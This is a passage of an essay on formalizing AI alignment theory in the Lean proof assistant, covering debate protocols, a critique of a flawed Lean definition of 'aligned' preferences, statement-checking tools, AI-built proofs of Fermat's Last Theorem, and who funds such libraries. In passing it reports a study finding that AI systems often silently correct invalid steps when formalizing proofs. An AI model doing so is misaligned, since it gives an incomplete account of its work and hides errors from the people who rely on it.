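Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei analysed it in 2018, assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate, a version in which the debaters and the judge both have limited computing power. The debaters argue about the result of a long computation that involves chance. The computation can consult an oracle, a source of random answers that might represent human judgement.

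Google DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves in Lean that the main protocol from the 2023 paper is correct. It does not cover memory use, and it measures time only by the number of oracle queries. These restrictions avoided the need for most of the complexity theory that Lean lacked.

They also changed a definition. The protocol works only if the computation is stable, meaning that slightly different probabilities from the oracle change the result only slightly. The paper requires this stability between any two oracles, while the Lean version requires it only between the oracle actually in use and others. More computations meet this weaker condition, so the Lean theorem is slightly stronger than the original, a modest example of the benefit that defenders of formalization promise.

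Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have since developed a different protocol, prover–estimator debate, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. It is meant to deal with arguments that contain a flaw neither side can locate. The Lean proof of the 2023 theorem is still valid, but it does not apply to the new protocol.

Lean can show what a change breaks, but that did not help here because the researchers wrote a new definition and left the old one unchanged. There were therefore no errors for an agent to repair, and users had no signal that research had moved on. The existing code evidently did not stop the researchers from moving on, which is mildly reassuring about sunk effort. However, the project was small and predates the strong provers that might have kept working on the old protocol.

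The code's most useful lesson for infra-Bayesianism may be its organization. Its files on finite probability distributions and on computations that consult oracles do not depend on the rules of any particular debate, so someone formalizing the new protocol could probably reuse them and replace only the files on the protocol itself. An infra-Bayesian library could likewise keep finite measures and worst-case values separate from the current definition of a hypothesis, and label that definition provisional.

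## When a checked theorem is not the intended one

When a participant extended the natural latents theorem to many observables, Lean accepted a valid proof about the wrong kind of latent. Even when the statement is right, the proof may rest on an assumption that someone added along the way. The checker may also have a bug that causes it to accept an invalid proof. These failures need different remedies, and Lean's developers can fix only the last.

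Lean accepts everything in this short file, in which `odd` is the ordinary definition of an odd number:

```
theorem half_of_three : 3 / 2 = 1 := by decide

axiom trust_me : odd 4
theorem four_is_odd : odd 4 := trust_me
```

The top theorem can state something other than what was intended. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of an AI system trying to formalize 3/2 = 1.5. Unless told otherwise, Lean treats 3 and 2 as whole numbers and drops the remainder when dividing them, so 3/2 equals 1. The system can then end up with the theorem 3/2 = 1, which is true for whole-number division but isn't about the fraction.

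The statement `odd 4` means what it appears to mean, and it is false. Its proof cites an axiom, `trust_me`, which Lean accepts without proof. The command that prints a theorem's axioms will reveal it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends this check, and treats it as separate from the harder question of whether a theorem is the one its author claims to have proved. The command does not reveal an assumption written into the theorem itself. For example, someone could prove "if 4 is odd, then 4 is odd" without any new axiom and call the result `four_is_odd`. FormalSLT's automatic acceptance checks also miss such assumptions.

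The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records the repair of a kernel fault that could have let Lean accept a false theorem. Its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) records the repair of three more, which AI testing had found. As de Moura explains in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Lean has several independent kernels and anyone can build another, so people can recheck an important proof with different software. One repair also protects every user who updates. Misstatements are harder to deal with because someone has to check each new theorem for them.

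### The expected utility theorem

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem and applies it to AI alignment. The theorem, published in the 1940s, is the usual justification for modelling rational agents as maximizing expected utility.

The theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each of finitely many outcomes. Write p ≽ q if an agent finds lottery p at least as good as q, and p ≻ q if it finds p strictly better. The theorem assumes four things:

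- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how they rank.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is better than q, and another is worse.

Then there is a function u, which gives each outcome x a utility u(x), such that p ≽ q exactly when

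Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

Any other function that does this has the form au + b with a > 0, so only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. To find the utilities, we can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. In Li's example, the best outcome is a holiday in Paris and the worst is a holiday in a remote village. If the agent is indifferent between Rome and a lottery with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, Rome has a utility of 0.7.

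Li's continuity axiom differs slightly from the one above. It applies whenever p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, so q can be the same as p. If both are Paris and r is the village, the axiom implies that some lottery between Paris and the village is strictly better than Paris. But Li also proves, from independence, that Paris is strictly better than every such lottery. The axioms therefore contradict each other unless the agent is indifferent between all lotteries. For such an agent the theorem is trivial, since every outcome can be given a utility of 0.

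The mistake is easy to fix. With the usual axiom, the proof must separately handle the cases where q is exactly as good as p or r, and both are simple. The proof that utilities are unique does not use continuity. Li's appendix also only outlines in prose the last steps of the existence proof, which show that the utility function represents the agent's preferences.

Li presents this version of continuity as more precise than the textbook one, especially in boundary cases, but it goes wrong in those cases. Li also reports checking that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but the printed code checks only independence. The same check for continuity would have failed for anyone who prefers Paris to the village.

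### What the code means by "aligned"

Li goes on to define aligned preferences for an AI system. They must satisfy the axioms and have a utility function, and they must meet two further conditions, given here with shortened names:

```
deference : ∀ p q, (∀ r, human p r → human q r) → pref p q
safety : ∀ p x, catastrophic x → p x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
```

Here `pref p q` means that the AI finds p at least as good as q, and `human` expresses the same relation for people.

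Li intends the deference condition to make the AI respect clear human preferences. In Li's prose, if people prefer p to everything they consider worse than q, the AI should prefer p to q. The code swaps p and q in the assumption. Suppose p is an epidemic and q is a cure. If people find something no better than the epidemic, they also find it no better than the cure, so the assumption holds. The AI must therefore rank the epidemic at least as high as the cure.

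The safety condition is meant to make the AI avoid catastrophes. It requires that, for any lottery with some chance of a catastrophe, there is a lottery that the AI finds at least as good. This is always true, because every lottery is at least as good as itself.

Requiring a strictly better lottery would not help much. Suppose an AI gives paradise a utility of 1, a catastrophe 0.9 and an ordinary day 0.5. It would meet this requirement, because it prefers paradise to any lottery that might end in catastrophe. But it would also choose a catastrophe over an ordinary day.

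Because of the faulty continuity axiom, an AI meets Li's definition only if it is indifferent between the epidemic and the cure, and between all other lotteries. Repairing only that axiom would make the definition worse, because an AI that maximized the exact opposite of human utility would then count as aligned, while one that shared people's preferences would not, unless people were indifferent to everything.

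The definition also lets whoever applies it choose the human preferences. With the axiom repaired, one could make any AI that maximizes expected utility satisfy the definition by inventing people with the opposite preferences.

A reward model learns from examples what people prefer. Li claims to prove that such a model's preferences are complete and transitive if the data contain at least one comparison, no two comparisons directly contradict each other, and the model fits them all. But in the code, this result is an axiom.

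The axiom is unproved, and it also makes the code inconsistent. The code ranks lotteries by expected utility by default, but a user can substitute another ranking. Someone could build a model that ranks only the single pair in its data. The axiom implies that this model can compare every pair, and from that contradiction one can prove anything in Lean, including 0 = 1. If the model had to use expected utility, the claim would be true for any data, because expected utilities are numbers and any two numbers can be compared.

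Other parts of the code also fall short of their descriptions.

| Li's description | What the printed code contains |
|---|---|
| A way to extract utilities from preferences | A placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome |
| A theorem that a policy never takes unsafe actions | A condition that the user must already have proved |
| Verified bounds on regret, the reward lost while learning | No definition of regret |

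Li calls the work on alignment "a significant advance in the metamathematics of AI alignment" and says it provides machine-checked guarantees. Even a flawless proof of the theorem would not support these claims, because the theorem establishes only that an agent with coherent preferences has a utility function, not which one. An agent that wanted as much suffering as possible could satisfy every axiom. Any guarantee of alignment would have to come from the added definitions, which are the parts that fail.

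### Why alignment theory is more exposed

Misstatements are common even in established mathematics. Yanahama and Sannai cite a mathematician who found many while formalizing problems posed by Paul Erdős, including missing assumptions and reformulations that changed the problem.

AI systems are much better at writing code that compiles than at preserving meaning. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent on ShadowBench, a test with research-level statements, wrote code that compiled for 61.8% of the statements but had the right meaning for only 11.2%. On a different benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Code produced at least one faithful formalization in four attempts for 79.8% of theorems with the paper's own tool, compared with 41.9% without it.

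Jana and colleagues also cite an expert review of a formalization by Claude. The review found that the model was good at repairing proofs but chose poor definitions. Another study they cite found that AI systems often silently correct invalid steps when they formalize a proof. This may suit someone who only wants the theorem, but it hides the error from anyone who plans to reuse the original argument.

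Alignment theory has fewer people who could catch such mistakes. Any economist who knows the expected utility theorem could have noticed the problem with Li's continuity axiom and looked up the right version, but "aligned" has no standard definition to look up. A wrong definition of a prime number would soon conflict with hundreds of known facts, while a new definition of an agent may have only a handful of theorems to check it against, all by the same author.

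The vocabulary makes this worse, because readers associate words such as "agent", "trust" and "aligned" with much that the formal definitions may not include. Renaming Li's `AlignedAIPreferences` to `Structure17` would not change what Lean can prove about it, but few people would then see it as progress on alignment. "Lottery" is much safer, because in this theory people expect it to mean only a list of probabilities.

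### Finding what people need to read

Yanahama and Sannai's Lean Atlas, which maps the dependencies between parts of a project, is one of several tools that make it easier to check whether a statement means what was intended. Its main feature, Lean Compass, starts from a chosen theorem and picks out the definitions and other declarations that can affect the theorem's meaning. It ignores anything that only the theorem's proof uses, because the kernel checks the proof. It keeps whatever the definitions use, because a mistake there can change what the theorem means. It also always lists the project's axioms.

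In six Lean projects, the average reduction in the number of declarations to read varied widely.

| Project | Average reduction |
|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | More than 99% |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 96.2% |
| Brownian motion | 94.4% |
| Theoretical physics library | 69.0% |
| Six milestones from the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 59.8% |
| Security of a digital signature scheme | 27.3% |

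The tool works best when a long proof leads to a simple statement. One theorem about Brownian motion depends on 227 of its project's declarations, but a reader needs to check only 14. For one theorem about digital signatures, a reader still needs to check eight of the nine declarations, because nearly all of them are definitions.

Alignment theories could fall at either end of the range. Duclaux and colleagues' library on cooperation between programs has 159,000 lines, but readers must study only ten definitions. Logical induction would benefit less, since even stating its criterion takes several layers of definitions. The percentages also do not measure how long the reading takes or how many errors it catches. The amount of reading was not the obstacle with Li's definition of alignment, which is about twenty lines long.

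Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, start from the paper instead. For each definition and theorem in it, their tool LeanTrail finds up to 20 possible counterparts in the Lean code. A language model then judges whether any of them states the same result. Separate software checks whether the proof depends on a `sorry` anywhere, so an error by the model cannot make an unfinished proof look finished.

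In one of their examples of a mismatch, the Lean version lets a constant vary from case to case when it should be the same in every case. The same mistake would make the natural latents theorem nearly trivial, because if its constant could depend on X and Y, one could usually pick a number large enough for the distribution at hand.

Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 definitions and results from three projects. It classified 91.8% correctly with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. These figures are less impressive than they look, because 50 of the 98 had no counterpart, so a tool that always answered "missing" would have scored 51%.

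When LeanTrail used Gemini, 17.9% of its reports that a result was fully formalized were wrong. With GPT-6 Sol, none of these reports were wrong, but it recognized only about half of the fully formalized results. For a theory with few expert readers, too much caution is the better fault because it causes some unnecessary reading but not false confidence. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every report of a complete formalization.

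LeanTrail might have caught the mismatch between the prose and the code in Li's deference condition. The continuity axiom has no such mismatch for it to flag, because Li's paper and code contain the same mistake.

### Fixing the statement in advance

Comparator can only check a proof against the statement in the trusted file, so people have to get that statement right first. In the public benchmark behind lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, people review each problem before it is added, and Comparator checks the solutions. Most of the problems use existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additions. Many alignment theories would need far more than a page, and reviewers would have to check all of it.

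The trusted file also has to contain the right definitions. De Moura illustrates Comparator with a file in which the solver must fill in both a number and a proof that it exceeds 37. A solver can choose 38, which is fine for that exercise. But if a file left the definition of "aligned" blank and required a proof that aligned systems are safe, a prover could define the word so that no system is aligned, which would make the theorem true but useless.

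Unlike these tools, a simple test would have revealed that Li's axioms exclude every agent with a preference. Before proving anything else, an author can give one example that satisfies the definition and one that does not, as Ondras did for the source that vouches for agents' commitments. For Li's axioms, the first example could be an agent that prefers Paris to the village. For the definition of alignment, an AI that shares people's preferences should pass and one with the opposite preferences should fail. An AI prover could do most of this work, and if it proved that no suitable example existed, the author would know that the definition was wrong.

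## Whether to formalize now or leave it to later systems

An AI system that can test a definition can also write one, so a researcher might reasonably wait to formalize. The December 2024 post urged people to prepare because its author expected strong provers to arrive before systems that could do the preparation. But in the second half of 2026, AI systems began to formalize very long proofs, and then whole subjects, with little human help.

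### Eleven days for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to formalize a proof in Lean, with a five-year grant, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In August 2026, before that effort was finished, dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents completed a Lean proof in 11 days, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes.

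Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a check with Comparator confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement. People sometimes told the agents what to do first but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line goal.

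The agents repeatedly beat their own forecasts. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's, a major ingredient, and they finished it that evening. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by 9 November Anthropic's researchers could do the whole job in 30 hours, about a ninth of the original time.

The August run used about six billion output tokens. At $50 per million, that would cost $300,000, far more than most alignment theorists could spend. But Anthropic's researchers also formalized a smaller result, Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. That took three days and three personal subscriptions.

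### A day for local smoothing

New proofs can now be formalized in Lean almost as soon as they exist. OpenAI announced three discoveries on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and says that waves can focus most extremely only for a brief time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than the worst case. According to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, OpenAI's model produced the proof on 18 October, and the Lean version was ready the next day.

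The second discovery also took a day to formalize. It refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a computer needs to determine whether a logical formula can be made true. The third is a rigorous construction of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force between quarks. The model had a prose proof on 18 September, and formal verification finished four weeks later, on 16 October. Quantum field theory needs far more specialized definitions than a statement about waves or formulas, which may explain part of the delay.

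Systems have also begun to formalize entire textbooks. Quanta Magazine reports that a Meta paper in May claimed to have formalized 26 of them but was full of errors. In November the startup Axiom Math announced Lean versions of the Stacks Project, a huge open textbook of algebraic geometry, and of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. While doing this, Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Independent experts told the magazine they were satisfied with the company's work.

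Formalizing the Stacks Project is closer to what alignment theory needs than formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, because the Stacks Project is a textbook, which people consult for its definitions as well as its theorems. If AI systems can formalize the Stacks Project, they can presumably formalize a few dozen pages on logical induction. A theorist who writes clear prose today could then get the Lean version later with very little effort. Nobody would now choose to spend two years on mostly manual work, as Sonoda and colleagues did. Mayer's agents also seem to have answered Kosoy's question from definitions in ordinary mathematical language.

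### What the Fermat agents did not have to get right

The goal of the Fermat project is a one-line statement about whole numbers only. To prove it, the agents had to define elliptic curves, modular forms and many other objects. Like Mayer's relay words, these objects do not appear in the final statement, so a slightly wrong definition could not have changed what the theorem means.

The agents made mistakes in their intermediate statements. They posted these statements to a shared graph that linked each theorem to the simpler ones it depended on, and other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent found that it had approved a false lemma. It had assumed that two things are equal if multiplying each by r gives the same result. This is false for the objects in question, as it is on a clock face, where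 doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock.

A false lemma of this kind can waste effort, but it can't corrupt the result, because Lean will not accept a proof of it. A poor definition of a safe agent can corrupt the result, because provers can derive any number of correct theorems from it. In alignment theory the doubtful definitions are part of the goal, so there is no simple statement about whole numbers to check them against.

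Even in ordinary mathematics, checking statements takes longer than producing them. Leech and colleagues report that four days after OpenAI released its 372 results in October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The Stacks Project is better evidence that AI systems can handle definitions, but algebraic geometers have spent decades agreeing on what its terms mean, and thousands of them could notice a mistake.

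Later systems will probably be better at working out what an author meant, but they can't work out something the author has not decided. A system that read all of Kosoy's posts on infra-Bayesianism would find several incompatible definitions of a belief and no decision about which to use. It could ask her, but that works only as long as the people who invented a theory are still around, interested, and able to remember why they rejected the alternatives.

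Some of the work can't be left to later systems, but less than in 2024. According to a September 2026 post on Computational Complexity, people no longer need to write Lean or Python themselves because AI can generate both. The theorist still has to choose the definitions, supply examples that should and should not satisfy them, and read the generated code.

### Starting again from scratch

Another reason to formalize now is that AI systems don't automatically produce work that later projects can reuse. In *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) list eight recent results in information theory that people obtained with AI assistance. Six have Lean proofs, but Yan and colleagues find these hard to reuse. One of these proofs, about the limits of error-correcting codes, is so long that nobody could read it line by line. To verify another new proof,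 current models typically start from scratch and generate another enormous file.

Their remedy is a library of shared definitions, beginning with rate–distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression. It gives the fewest bits per symbol a sender needs if the receiver can tolerate a given average error. Suppose a source produces a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 with probability 0.3, and mistaking a 0 for a 1 counts as an error of 2. A receiver who always guesses 1 needs no bits and has an average error of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, but reducing the error further requires the sender to send some bits.

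Yan and colleagues first checked the definitions and theorem statements against the intended mathematics and only then used AI to complete the proofs, which is the order the proposal for alignment theory recommends. This order forced them to make choices that a textbook can leave vague. One standard textbook calls an error level D achievable if the average error of longer and longer codes has a limit of at most D. But an average error that alternates forever between 0.1 and 0.2 has no limit. Yan and colleagues instead use the highest level to which the error keeps returning, here 0.2, because that always exists. Keeping only every other code reconciles the two definitions in this example, but someone has to prove that before combining theorems based on both.

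The library defines entropy, mutual information and KL divergence, which the theory of natural latents uses to measure errors. An alignment project on natural latents could import these definitions instead of writing its own.

The Fermat project provides evidence on both sides. Anthropic acknowledges that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept, but Buzzard examined it and said that AI formalizations are now robust enough to build on. The project adapted 106 files from two existing Lean projects, one of them Buzzard's, and followed the plan of Buzzard's project for the opening steps. The agents also saved a lot of time by reusing work from earlier in the run. One of them finished a step in two hours and 16 minutes that another had expected to take weeks, mostly because a proof it had written days earlier already contained the hard part.

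DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what depended on what and duplicated one another's work. The Prove2Me platform, which solved this problem, maintains the shared graph of statements. It keeps each statement in a separate file from its proof, with a description in ordinary language so that agents can search for it. So even a team of AI agents needed an agreed set of statements before it could make progress on the proofs.

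How much the reuse problem matters will depend on how easily agents can redo proofs. If they can rebuild a 13-million-line proof in 30 hours, few people will care that the old version was unreadable. Rebuilding proofs quickly helps less with incompatible definitions, which the learning-theory libraries already have. An AI system can try to prove that two definitions are equivalent, but if they aren't, people have to choose between them.

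### Whether proofs are the bottleneck

Some researchers would say that both sides are arguing about the wrong stage of the work. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Alex Altair, 2025) describes the field as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon by almost entirely mathematical means. Its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. After more than three years, Altair did not yet have a theory that made strong claims, and expected that it might take a few more. In reply to a critic, Altair wrote that many theorems end up discarded, and that even more of the work that comes before theorems does too.

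If theorists spend most of their time on work other than proofs, better provers will not help much. Suppose, for illustration, that a theorist spends a fifth of the working week on proofs. A prover that supplied every proof instantly would still leave the other four-fifths of the work, so the theorist would be only 1.25 times as fast. Formalizing known results would help even less. The Next Web reports that Buzzard, who knows the Fermat code better than almost anyone outside Anthropic, says we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

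Altair's model of success is the theory of computation. Once Alan Turing had found the right definition of a computing machine, people could prove important things about computation without consulting the physical world again. A critic in the comments thought this example misleading, because computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, and people remember it because it worked, while most elegant mathematics never applies to anything. The critic also argued that researchers who can't think of a relevant experiment have no way to discover that their theory is wrong. Another reader replied that thought alone has produced a large share of science's foundational ideas, and that most experiments are eventually discarded too.

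Lean can't help settle that dispute, because it can't test whether a definition fits the world. But the history of Turing's definition suggests that the search for concepts and the search for proofs are hard to separate. Altair had supposed that Turing was trying to understand computation in order to build better computers, but readers pointed out that his 1936 paper answered a purely mathematical question. David Hilbert had asked whether some procedure can decide, for any statement of logic, whether it is provable. To prove that no procedure can, Turing first had to define exactly what a procedure is.

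Altair describes a working day that includes trying to formulate and prove theorems, and constantly worries while formulating conjectures about whether the assumptions match reality. A prover can't determine whether they do, but it can quickly show what they imply. For instance, Claude's counterexample to the stricter version of the natural latents theorem revealed a fact about the concept itself, and may have saved people months of trying to prove something false.

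This kind of help is possible only once an idea is precise enough to be disproved, and much of what Altair describes happens before that. It also doesn't require much of a library, since a clear conjecture in prose was enough to produce that counterexample. A researcher still looking for the right concept has good reason to state conjectures precisely and give them to a prover, but less reason to build a library around the current candidate.

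### A break-even calculation

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these arguments combine. Suppose that formalizing a theory's definitions costs c now and would cost d in a year. With probability p, the definitions survive the year unchanged, and having the library a year earlier is worth v. Otherwise, the library is worthless and someone has to pay d for a new one.

Formalizing now is worth pv − c − (1 − p)d on average, while waiting costs d. The advantage of formalizing now is therefore

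p(v + d) − c.

Let c be $5,000, with $1,000 for computing, about what each of Garg's papers cost, and $4,000 for 40 hours of an expert's reading. If computing becomes ten times cheaper in a year and the cost of reading stays the same, d is $4,100. Let a year's earlier use be worth $10,000. Let p be 0.95 for a stable theory such as logical induction and 0.3 for an unstable one such as infra-Bayesianism. The table gives the advantage of formalizing now, first with these figures and then with one figure changed at a time.

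| Assumptions | Stable theory | Unstable theory |
|---|---|---|
| As above | +$8,395 | −$770 |
| Formalizing now costs $10,000 | +$3,395 | −$5,770 |
| Formalizing in a year costs only $500 | +$4,975 | −$1,850 |
| Nobody uses the library in the first year | −$1,105 | −$3,770 |
| The chance of survival is 0.6 | +$3,460 | +$3,460 |

For the stable theory, only a change in the value of early use would reverse the decision about whether to formalize now. Even if formalization were free in a year, formalizing now would be worthwhile as long as the earlier use was worth more than $5,000/0.95, or about $5,260. The decision therefore depends less on the progress of AI systems than on whether anyone intends to prove theorems with the library in the coming months, as some people already do for logical induction.

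For the unstable theory, the decision depends mainly on the chance of survival. Formalizing now is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 5,000/14,100, or about 35%. A higher value could also justify it, but that value would have to exceed about $12,600, compared with about $1,200 for the stable theory. Cheaper formalization in a year makes waiting more attractive in both cases but doesn't change either decision.

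The calculation leaves out what people learn from writing a definition in Lean, which they keep even if they abandon the definition. In the unstable case, finding a single flaw worth $1,000 to the theory's authors would turn the $770 loss into a $230 gain. The calculation also leaves out the chance that an early library makes people reluctant to change a bad definition, which would count against formalizing now. Nobody has measured either effect, and the margin is narrow enough that either could change the answer.

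## Who pays for the work

The break-even calculation counts the benefits to everyone who might use a library, but whoever writes it pays the cost. Suppose ten research groups would equally share the $10,000 benefit of having a stable theory's definitions a year early. Together they would come out $8,395 ahead, but a group that paid the whole cost for a tenth of the benefit would lose $155. If it expected another group to do the work next year anyway, paying now would leave it $4,050 worse off than waiting. Each group therefore does best by leaving the job to someone else.

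Researchers also tend to earn much more credit for theorems than for definitions that help other people prove them. The independent Lean statement that did most to confirm Lorell's theorem was a by-product of someone's attempt to prove the same conjecture. Upkeep is even less rewarding. A new version of Lean comes out about once a month, so a library still needs updating after its grant ends. The student library of December 2024 had stalled by the end of the winter break.

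Even Mathlib has struggled to keep up with reviews. Renaissance Philanthropy's 2025 job advert, *Mathematical Research Engineer, Mathlib Initiative*, reported more than 400 proposed changes in the library's review queue and over 1,000 more outside it. Contributors were waiting weeks for an expert to read their work.

### Resolution and its grant

Resolution is the alignment organization best placed to pay for a library. The nonprofit launched in 2026 as Sequent and announced its new name two weeks later. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, is one of the three researchers who analysed debate in 2018.

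In July 2026 Resolution announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organization needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, though Resolution wants to raise larger sums from several sources later.

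Resolution is betting that theory is easier to automate than experimental work. Irving told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that AI models are better at tasks with verifiable results, such as proofs. Proofs also help people decide which automated research to pursue. Resolution's founding post claimed that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a pseudo-proof is worth hundreds.

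That argument applies to proofs but not to choosing what to prove. According to the founding post, choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and current models have less of the necessary judgement than the best human researchers. The organization's theories will also probably be toy models, according to the post, so an experiment could add confidence even after a formal proof. Irving is still fairly hopeful about finding good definitions because so few people have looked for them. He thinks strong theorists could make progress in six months or a year if the right definitions turn out to be mathematically shallow.

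### Whether Resolution plans a library

The work Irving describes is close to the proposal to formalize alignment theory. People would "play in definition space" while models generate conjectures, prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical experiments. But he does not say the definitions would be in Lean, and the founding post describes the near-term task as getting models to do informal mathematics at a high level. The post mentions checks like those software teams use, such as having a model from another family review the work.

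One job listing hints at more formal work. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists "autoformalization tooling" among the duties of a job at Resolution, though an AI system wrote that summary. Such tools would make a library easier to write, but a group can use them for years and still end up with a separate set of definitions for every paper.

Resolution's public plans are to use provers and build tools for them, but they don't include a commitment to shared formal definitions. Resolution intends to publish openly by default, subject to a check for dangerous uses, and hopes to share its automation with similar organizations. Sharing could conflict with the security it needs to get access to the most advanced models.

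The regranting budget is more promising. Resolution calls it small and plans to spend it on good alignment research elsewhere and on "shared community infrastructure that we depend on". Lean and Mathlib would presumably qualify. A library of alignment definitions is a harder case because it hasn't been written yet, so nobody depends on it.

The work would cost very little by Resolution's standards. A thousandth of the base grant, $108,000, would pay for the definitions of 21 theories at the $5,000 each assumed in the break-even calculation. The $5,000 could easily be several times too low, but $108,000 is less than three months' pay for one of Resolution's senior engineers in Berkeley or London, whose advertised salary is $451,000. Finding people who can read the definitions and know what they should mean would be much harder than finding the money to pay them.

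### An agent foundations team with reservations

Resolution has since hired some of those people. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, by Jeremy Gillen, lists the team's members as Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen helped find the flaw in the natural latents proof, and Garrabrant is the first author of the logical induction paper. The team is working on how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory. Lean code already exists for related questions in all three areas.

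Gillen thinks the team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally considers delaying or stopping the race towards it a higher priority than technical research. The team joined Resolution partly to try to speed up research with AI, but he is unsure how much this will help. He also worried that an organization devoted to automating alignment research might end up improving AI capabilities in general. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid this, but the team does not want its joining to count as a moral or technical endorsement of everything else there.

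A team with these views may not want to spend its time on a library. It describes its aim as creating new theory for understanding minds, and a group still looking for its concepts gains little from formalizing them. Logical induction is the exception because its definition is stable and Garrabrant could settle what the paper meant wherever writing it in Lean requires choosing an interpretation. A small regrant to an outside Lean author, with a few days of Garrabrant's time for review, would probably achieve more than spending the same sum on any newer theory.

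### Smaller alignment funders and groups

Before founding Resolution, the AISI team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund for alignment research. Alex Holness-Tofts, now a Resolution cofounder, led the fund's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The learning theory section of the fund's agenda, UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, covers how training and a model's built-in biases affect its behaviour in new situations. A library of generalization bounds would be relevant to that topic, as would Kosoy's attempt to extend such bounds to agents.

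One recipient is AIXI Labs, which studies variants of AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis. The group wants to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and also to develop safer agents. AIXI Labs reports grants from the Alignment Project and from AISTOF, another AI safety fund, and says one of its founders is also funded by Coefficient Giving. It does not give the amounts.

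AIXI has an exact definition, so it would be a natural candidate to formalize in Lean. However, anyone who paid for that work would be taking a side in a dispute over whether AIXI models the right problem. A reader of the group's announcement objected that AIXI takes its reward as given, whereas developers use reward to signal what they want, and the real problem is conveying that to the AI. On this view, a library built around AIXI would make it easy to prove theorems that don't address the real problem.

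CORAL, the laboratory where Kosoy and Mayer work, already has Lean definitions, which Mayer's agents wrote while answering Kosoy's question about sequence prediction. Dovetail, a group that does mathematical AI safety research, has offered to pay for Lean work directly. *Lean Proof Contractor*, a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, advertises for someone to convert the group's proofs to Lean and write extensions to Mathlib. This is a sensible way for a small group to buy skills it lacks, but a contractor who leaves once the proofs compile won't be there to fix them when they later break.

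Alignment donors may need persuading to pay for anything more general. When Rajarshi, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, put a plan to train more people in formalization to the effective altruism community, one reader replied that it was unclear why more contributions to Mathlib would be good for AI safety. To this reader, the plan seemed to address the risks of AI being dumb, when the risks of AI being smart mattered more. That objection applies less to a library of alignment definitions than to general mathematics, but gaps in the general mathematics often delay the definitions.

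### Who pays for Lean and Mathlib

Formal mathematics had very little money until recently. The Simons Foundation reports that for several years after 2015, only one person besides de Moura was adding code to Lean. In 2021 the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre focused on Lean. In 2023 de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a nonprofit that develops the software.

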